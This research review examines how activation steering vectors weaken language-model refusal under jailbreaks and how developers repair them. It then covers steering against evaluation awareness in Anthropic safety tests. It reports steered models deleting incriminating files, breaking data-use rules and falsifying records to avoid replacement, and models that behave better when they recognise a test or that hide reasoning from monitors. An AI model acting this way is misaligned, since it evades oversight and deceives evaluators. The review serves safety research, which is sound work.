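Li and colleagues think steering affects safety because steering vectors overlap with a direction that controls refusal. Earlier work had found that adding this direction makes a model refuse and removing it makes the model comply. Li and colleagues computed the direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and chose the version that controlled refusal best. Adding a steering vector should weaken refusal if the vector points partly away from this direction, and strengthen refusal if it points partly along it.

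To test this, they measured how fast the harmful compliance rate C changes with the steering coefficient:

slope = [C(1.5) − C(−1.5)] / 3

If the rate is 10% at −1.5 and 40% at 1.5, for example, the slope is 10 points per unit. For each model, they then fitted a straight line that predicts a vector's slope from its cosine with the refusal direction. They also removed the overlapping part from each vector v,

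v⊥ = v − (v · r) r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and measured the effect of what was left. These are the results under one of the two jailbreaks, where the pattern was clearest:

| Model | Variance in slope explained by cosine | Average change in compliance rate: original vectors | Average change: overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
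| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma-7B | 87% | 5.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 13.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 20.6 points | 17.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88% | 12.7 points | 10.2 points |

The changes are averages of absolute values, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. In five of the six models, the cosine predicted a vector's effect very well. The exception, Qwen2.5-3B, hardly reacted to any of the vectors under this jailbreak, so there was little effect to predict. Judging by the statistics for that model, Li and colleagues appear to have fitted the line to only about nine vectors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

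The last two columns fit the explanation less well. Removing the overlap with r reduced the average change by only about 15–25% in the five larger models, but it should have prevented most of the change if the overlap were the cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed.

Overlap can predict an effect that it mostly doesn't cause. Suppose that a model refuses more when its activation moves along either direction r, which researchers have found, or direction q, which they haven't, and that each unit of movement along either one lowers the harmful compliance rate by one percentage point.

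| Vector | Part along r | Part along q | Change in compliance rate | Change after removing the part along r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −4 | +5 | +4 |
| B | −0.5 | −2 | +2.5 | +2 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 | −2 |
| D | 0 | −4 | +4 | +4 |

For vectors A, B and C, the part along r predicts the change perfectly because the part along q is always four times as large. But removing the part along r prevents only a fifth of the change. Vector D has no overlap with r, so a developer who checked only r would think it was safe.

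### Why low overlap is not evidence of safety

Ong and colleagues tested the same explanation on their 67-behaviour matrix and found almost no support for it. For 26 of the behaviours they steered in Gemma-3-4B, they correlated each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its measured effect on refusal. If overlap were the main factor, the correlation should be strongly positive, but it was 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05 in three versions of the analysis. They conclude that a low cosine with a safety direction is not evidence that a vector is safe.

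With 26 behaviours, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.57. There could be a moderate relationship, but not one as strong as Li and colleagues found. Several differences between the studies might explain the discrepancy.

The difference in prompts probably matters most. Li and colleagues found the clearest pattern under a jailbreak, when a model may be so close to switching from refusing to complying that a slight push can decide the outcome. Ong and colleagues used no jailbreaks, and only 16 of their 96 prompts concerned possibly harmful topics. Some of those 16 were harmless questions that only sounded dangerous. On most of the other prompts the model had nothing to refuse, so a vector that weakened refusal would barely have changed the average score.

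They also steered Gemma-3-4B weakly, with pushes of at most 6% of a typical activation's length in the usual range. They measured refusal by having a judge rate each response, whereas Li and colleagues counted harmful answers. A model could sound less cautious without giving harmful information, or give it while still sounding cautious. Weak pushes and prompts with little to refuse would both make real changes in refusal small compared with the noise in the scores. This may also have happened to Qwen2.5-3B in the audit.

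The choice of vectors could matter too. Some of Li and colleagues' trait vectors pointed clearly towards the refusal direction, and others clearly away from it. Many of Ong and colleagues' behaviours concern style, teaching or coding. If their vectors all had cosines close to zero with the refusal direction, the cosines would vary so little that a correlation would be hard to detect. Finding out which differences matter would require testing both sets of vectors on the same model with the same prompts.

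The two studies agree, though, that a large negative cosine with the refusal direction is a good reason to worry about a vector, at least under jailbreaks, but that a cosine near zero does not show the vector is safe. After Li and colleagues removed the overlap, every vector had a cosine of exactly zero with the refusal direction they had used, yet on Qwen2.5-14B the vectors still changed the harmful compliance rate by an average of 17.4 points.

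In *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering strongly along random directions also made models comply with harmful requests, even though random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

Another test is to reverse a vector. This also reverses its overlap, so a vector that weakens refusal when added should strengthen it when subtracted. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, found roughly this pattern in two Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, adding and subtracting the vectors both weakened refusal on average. Under one jailbreak, the harmful compliance rate rose by 14.3 points at a coefficient of 1 and by 12.7 points at −1. But these figures combine three behaviours, and the unsteered model complied so rarely that a fall in compliance for one behaviour could hardly offset a rise for another. Overlap might therefore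 still explain the result.

### Removing the part that weakens refusal

If the known refusal direction isn't the right one to remove, a developer can search for a better one. Li and Kasneci's method learns a direction b and removes the vector's component along it, as Li and colleagues did with r. They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name. It chooses b to make refusal as strong as possible under two constraints:

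minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε and L_false ≤ 0

The safety loss compares how likely the steered and unsteered models are to produce words typical of a refusal, such as "cannot", when they read a harmful request. If p(s) is the unsteered model's probability for such a word s and q(s) is the steered model's, the loss at one position is

Σₛ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

For a single word with p = 0.8, a steered probability of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.55, and a steered probability of 0.9 gives a loss of −0.09. The loss covers only the first four tokens of a reply, because refusals usually begin there. This choice matches Xiong and colleagues' explanation that the opening matters most.

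L_effect measures how far the new vector changes the model's output from what the original vector produced, on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. L_false measures any increase in the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Each constraint has a weight λ, which the method updates after every step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(L − ε))

Here η is a step size. The weight grows while the steered model violates the constraint and shrinks once the model satisfies it. Developers therefore don't have to set the balance between the three goals by hand, but they still have to choose ε, which sets how much of the intended effect the method may lose.

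Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three behaviours that are easy to steer: corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They measured harmful compliance on plain requests and under six jailbreaks, three of which they had not used to learn b. The table gives the average rate at a coefficient of 1, with the rate for the worst combination of behaviour and jailbreak in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
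|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the known refusal direction prevented 13% of the average increase on Qwen2.5-7B, 45% on Qwen2.5-14B and 15% on Llama. Removing the learned direction prevented 93% on Llama and more than 100% on both Qwen models. This also worked against the three jailbreaks that were not used to learn the direction. Across all strengths and jailbreaks, the average rate for the new vectors was never more than 5 points above that of the unsteered model.

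The new vectors largely preserved the intended steering effect. A judge model rated how strongly the responses showed the intended behaviour, and the new vectors produced 105% of the original change on Qwen2.5-7B, 88% on Qwen2.5-14B and 113% on Llama. The clearest loss was on Qwen2.5-14B with positive coefficients, where they produced about 75%. Values above 100% may be partly due to the general form of the method, which rescales the new vector to the length of the old one and so strengthens its remaining components.

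Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed. On XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous, the new vectors raised the refusal rate by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model's.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that weakens refusal is largely separable from the part that produces the intended behaviour. Their own test of the constraints makes the separation look less clean. These are the changes they measured for the corrigibility vector on Llama, compared with no steering:

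| Method | Harmful compliance (points) | Intended behaviour (0–10 scale) | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Both constraints | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on loss of effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without the limit on loss of effect, the method found a direction whose removal protected refusal but reversed the intended behaviour. Removing any of many directions would evidently restore refusal, and the main difficulty is finding one whose removal leaves the rest of the vector intact. Removing more directions didn't help either. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions lowered harmful compliance by 8.7 points instead of 6.8, but more than halved the intended effect.

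On Qwen2.5-7B, the new vectors reduced harmful compliance to 15.7%, far below the unsteered model's 24.5%. A vector that only stopped interfering with refusal would have left the rate near 24.5%, so these vectors must also push the model towards refusing. The safety loss encourages this, because it keeps falling even after the steered model becomes more likely to refuse than the original. Some of the restored safety may therefore come from this push offsetting the harm the vectors still do to refusal.

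The main tests of Li and Kasneci's method all used difference-of-means vectors for behaviours that respond well to steering, so it is unclear how well the method would work on SAE features or on vectors that are already unreliable. The method also needs a set of harmful requests to learn from, and its optimisation protects only what its three losses measure, which doesn't include accuracy or social bias. *OPIUM* describes a different way to repair vectors, by matching the model's internal representations to those of a safer version, and applies it to refusal vectors that also block harmless requests.

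## Steering against evaluation awareness in safety tests

Off-target effects can also mislead researchers about a model they never meant to change. Developers test for dangerous behaviour by putting a model in invented situations, such as an office where it could delete evidence against itself. Recent models often recognise these situations as tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

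Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it did not trust the results because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

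A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding every run in which it mentions a test could miss some runs in which it recognised one. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness to see whether it behaved worse.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports the experiment. The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with a version from earlier in training. Several features had become more active on the safety tests, including "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". The researchers steered against four of these and six others they had picked more informally, such as "living in a simulation or dream".

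They also steered against four difference vectors, each computed from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." A vector from one pair includes every difference between the two prompts, including some that would cancel out in an average over many pairs.

The researchers subtracted a fixed multiple of each direction at every token. Unlike ablation, this changes the activation even where a feature is inactive.

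The researchers chose the steering strengths by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect that left the text coherent, and excluded garbled transcripts. They scaled all ten SAE directions to the same length, a fixed multiple of the average activation's length. They multiplied the four difference vectors by a single number, so the lengths of those vectors still varied. The card does not give either scaling factor.

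| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions: unsteered | Misaligned actions: steered | Misaligned actions: Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The honeypots tempt the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Steering with any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With most of them, it took misaligned actions on none of the prompts or on 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. In one scenario, the model had shared its company's techniques with students and could delete the files before an inspection. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered against the vector for "testing", it deleted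 the files.

Anthropic also steered the model in 50 longer scenarios in which another AI model played the auditor. These scenarios needed weaker steering because the original strength made the model less coherent. Steering against "fake or suspicious content" made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. In one case, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

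Steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 never behaved worse overall than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic takes this as evidence that evaluation awareness explains only part of the newer model's improvement. The older model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which would mean the comparison understates the improvement. But steering may not have removed all of the newer model's awareness, which would make the newer model look better than it should.

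### Three explanations for a rise in misbehaviour

Steering might raise the rate of misbehaviour because the model no longer recognises the test, which is what the researchers want to measure. But it could also weaken the model's safety training directly, as vectors for harmless goals such as JSON output have done, or simply disrupt its reasoning. Several controls would help to separate these explanations:

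| Control | What it helps to test | Use in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Random SAE features of the same length | General disruption | Ten features |
| Unrelated features that are active in the same scenarios | Disruption of anything the model is using | Not reported |
| Ability benchmarks on the steered model | General disruption | Only a filter for garbled text |
| The same steering where the model sees no test | Direct damage to safety training | Partly, through the financial crimes test |
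| Natural variation in the unsteered model | Whether the feature matters without steering | On the earlier version of the model |

Steering with random features caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so steering at that strength doesn't always make the model misbehave. It did make the model mention tests somewhat less often. A drop in such mentions can therefore come partly from disruption, even when the steering direction is unrelated to tests.

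Ten random features is a small sample, because even if one SAE feature in four raised misbehaviour, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). The random features also had the same length as the other SAE directions but not the difference vectors, so they are a weaker control for results such as the deleted files. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning in that example, because the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

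A stricter control would use features that are active in the same scenarios but are unrelated to tests. One of the features that became most active on the honeypots during training responds to colons after field names in JSON. If steering against this feature also led to misaligned actions, the effect would not be specific to evaluation awareness.

Comparing against random features doesn't rule out the possibility that steering directly damages safety training, because the random features may be unrelated to safety. Anthropic considers this explanation less likely, since the prompts used to compute the difference vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the text that activates the SAE features isn't about ethics. This is weak evidence, because a direction's label often doesn't predict its effects. For example, the "fake or suspicious content" feature also makes the model more likely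 to produce words such as "fraud". A model might use this feature to recognise real scams and harmful requests, so suppressing it could increase misbehaviour in real use as well as in tests.

The financial crimes test provides some evidence against direct damage to safety training. The model mentioned a test in only 10% of runs, so steering had less stated awareness to remove, and it caused no misaligned actions. General damage to safety training might have produced some misbehaviour here too. But the scenarios may have been less tempting, or the model may have recognised them as tests without saying so.

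The researchers also looked for a link between feature activity and misbehaviour without using steering. They sampled ten responses to each honeypot prompt from the earlier version of the model, which sometimes misbehaved on its own. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This method avoids the side effects of steering, but it shows only a correlation, and the features explained little of the variation in misbehaviour.

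### An example with two controls

Suppose a developer steers a model against evaluation awareness and measures how often it misbehaves. The developer also steers it in a random direction of the same length, and repeats everything in scenarios that the model takes to be real. These are invented results, with 1,000 runs for each entry:

| | Scenarios the model recognises as tests | Scenarios it takes to be real |
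|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 6% |
| Random direction | 5% | 9% |
| Against evaluation awareness | 10% | 11% |

In the recognised tests, steering against awareness raises the rate by 8 percentage points. Steering in the random direction raises it by 3, so general disruption doesn't explain the other 5 points.

In the scenarios that seem real, the model has little awareness to remove, yet steering against awareness still raises the misbehaviour rate by 2 points more than steering along the random direction does. This suggests that the steering directly damages safety training. If the effects add up, lower awareness accounts for 5 − 2 = 3 points. The model would then misbehave in about 5% of the tests if it didn't recognise them, which is half the steered model's rate.

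The calculation needs many runs. With 100 runs per entry, the 5-point gap between the steered and random rates in the recognised tests would have a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 12 points. With 1,000 runs per entry, the interval is about 3 to 7 points.

It also needs scenarios that the model treats as real. A developer with enough of them could measure the 6% directly and would have less need to steer. Ordinary harmful requests are easier to collect, but steering may damage the model's responses to them to a different degree than it damages the model's behaviour in a long scenario.

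### When steering changes little

If steering doesn't increase misbehaviour, the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or the chosen directions may have missed part of the concept, just as an SAE feature can fail to fire on relevant text. In the earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost every direction reduced stated awareness to zero, and misbehaviour rose more than in the final model. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on evaluation awareness. Another possible explanation is that the final model represents tests along more directions, so suppressing one removed less of its awareness.

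*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of directions that fail to capture the intended concept. It builds a direction for each layer from 16 pairs of prompts, each pair presenting the same task once as a test and once as real use. In five of the six models, the directions distinguished tests from real use best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were close to chance in the rest. If steering that model along a direction from one of those later layers had no effect, a developer would learn little about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

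Researchers can check whether steering removes enough awareness by trying it on a model whose behaviour in tests differs in a known way. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, for example, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints (notes about what kind of data the code expects) to Python code when it recognised a test, but not in ordinary use. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant a test. Steering made the model write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the cue was present.

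Hua and colleagues built the steering vector from the original model, before this training. This matters because a developer investigating a real model wouldn't know in advance what behaviour it hides. The experiment shows that steering can reveal behaviour that depends on recognising a test, but type hints have little to do with safety training, so the result doesn't show whether a rise in harmful behaviour under steering comes from lower awareness or from weaker safeguards.

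### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic gives two interpretations. The model may help with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, even in real use. In that case, the steered model would behave worse than the unsteered model does in real use.

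Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which interpretation is right. He also reports that steering made Claude Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but generally had little effect on unstated awareness. The modest increase in misuse may therefore understate how much misuse would rise if the model didn't recognise the tests at all.

Stated awareness may also be becoming a less reliable measure. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic accidentally trained two later models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, on the content of their written reasoning. That training may have taught them to leave out thoughts that would look bad to a monitor.

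Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) again includes an experiment that suppresses evaluation awareness. The researchers also steered Mythos 5 against "grader awareness", its recognition that something will score its work, and this changed how it communicated in coding tasks. In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

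Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, seems to recognise tests more often than earlier models. For the model's card, Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of simulated scenarios, and a judge model scored whether evaluation awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card includes almost nothing about whether awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how much. A judge's reading of internal activity can suggest that awareness influenced a choice, but it can't show what the model would have done without it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the model's frequent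 suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.
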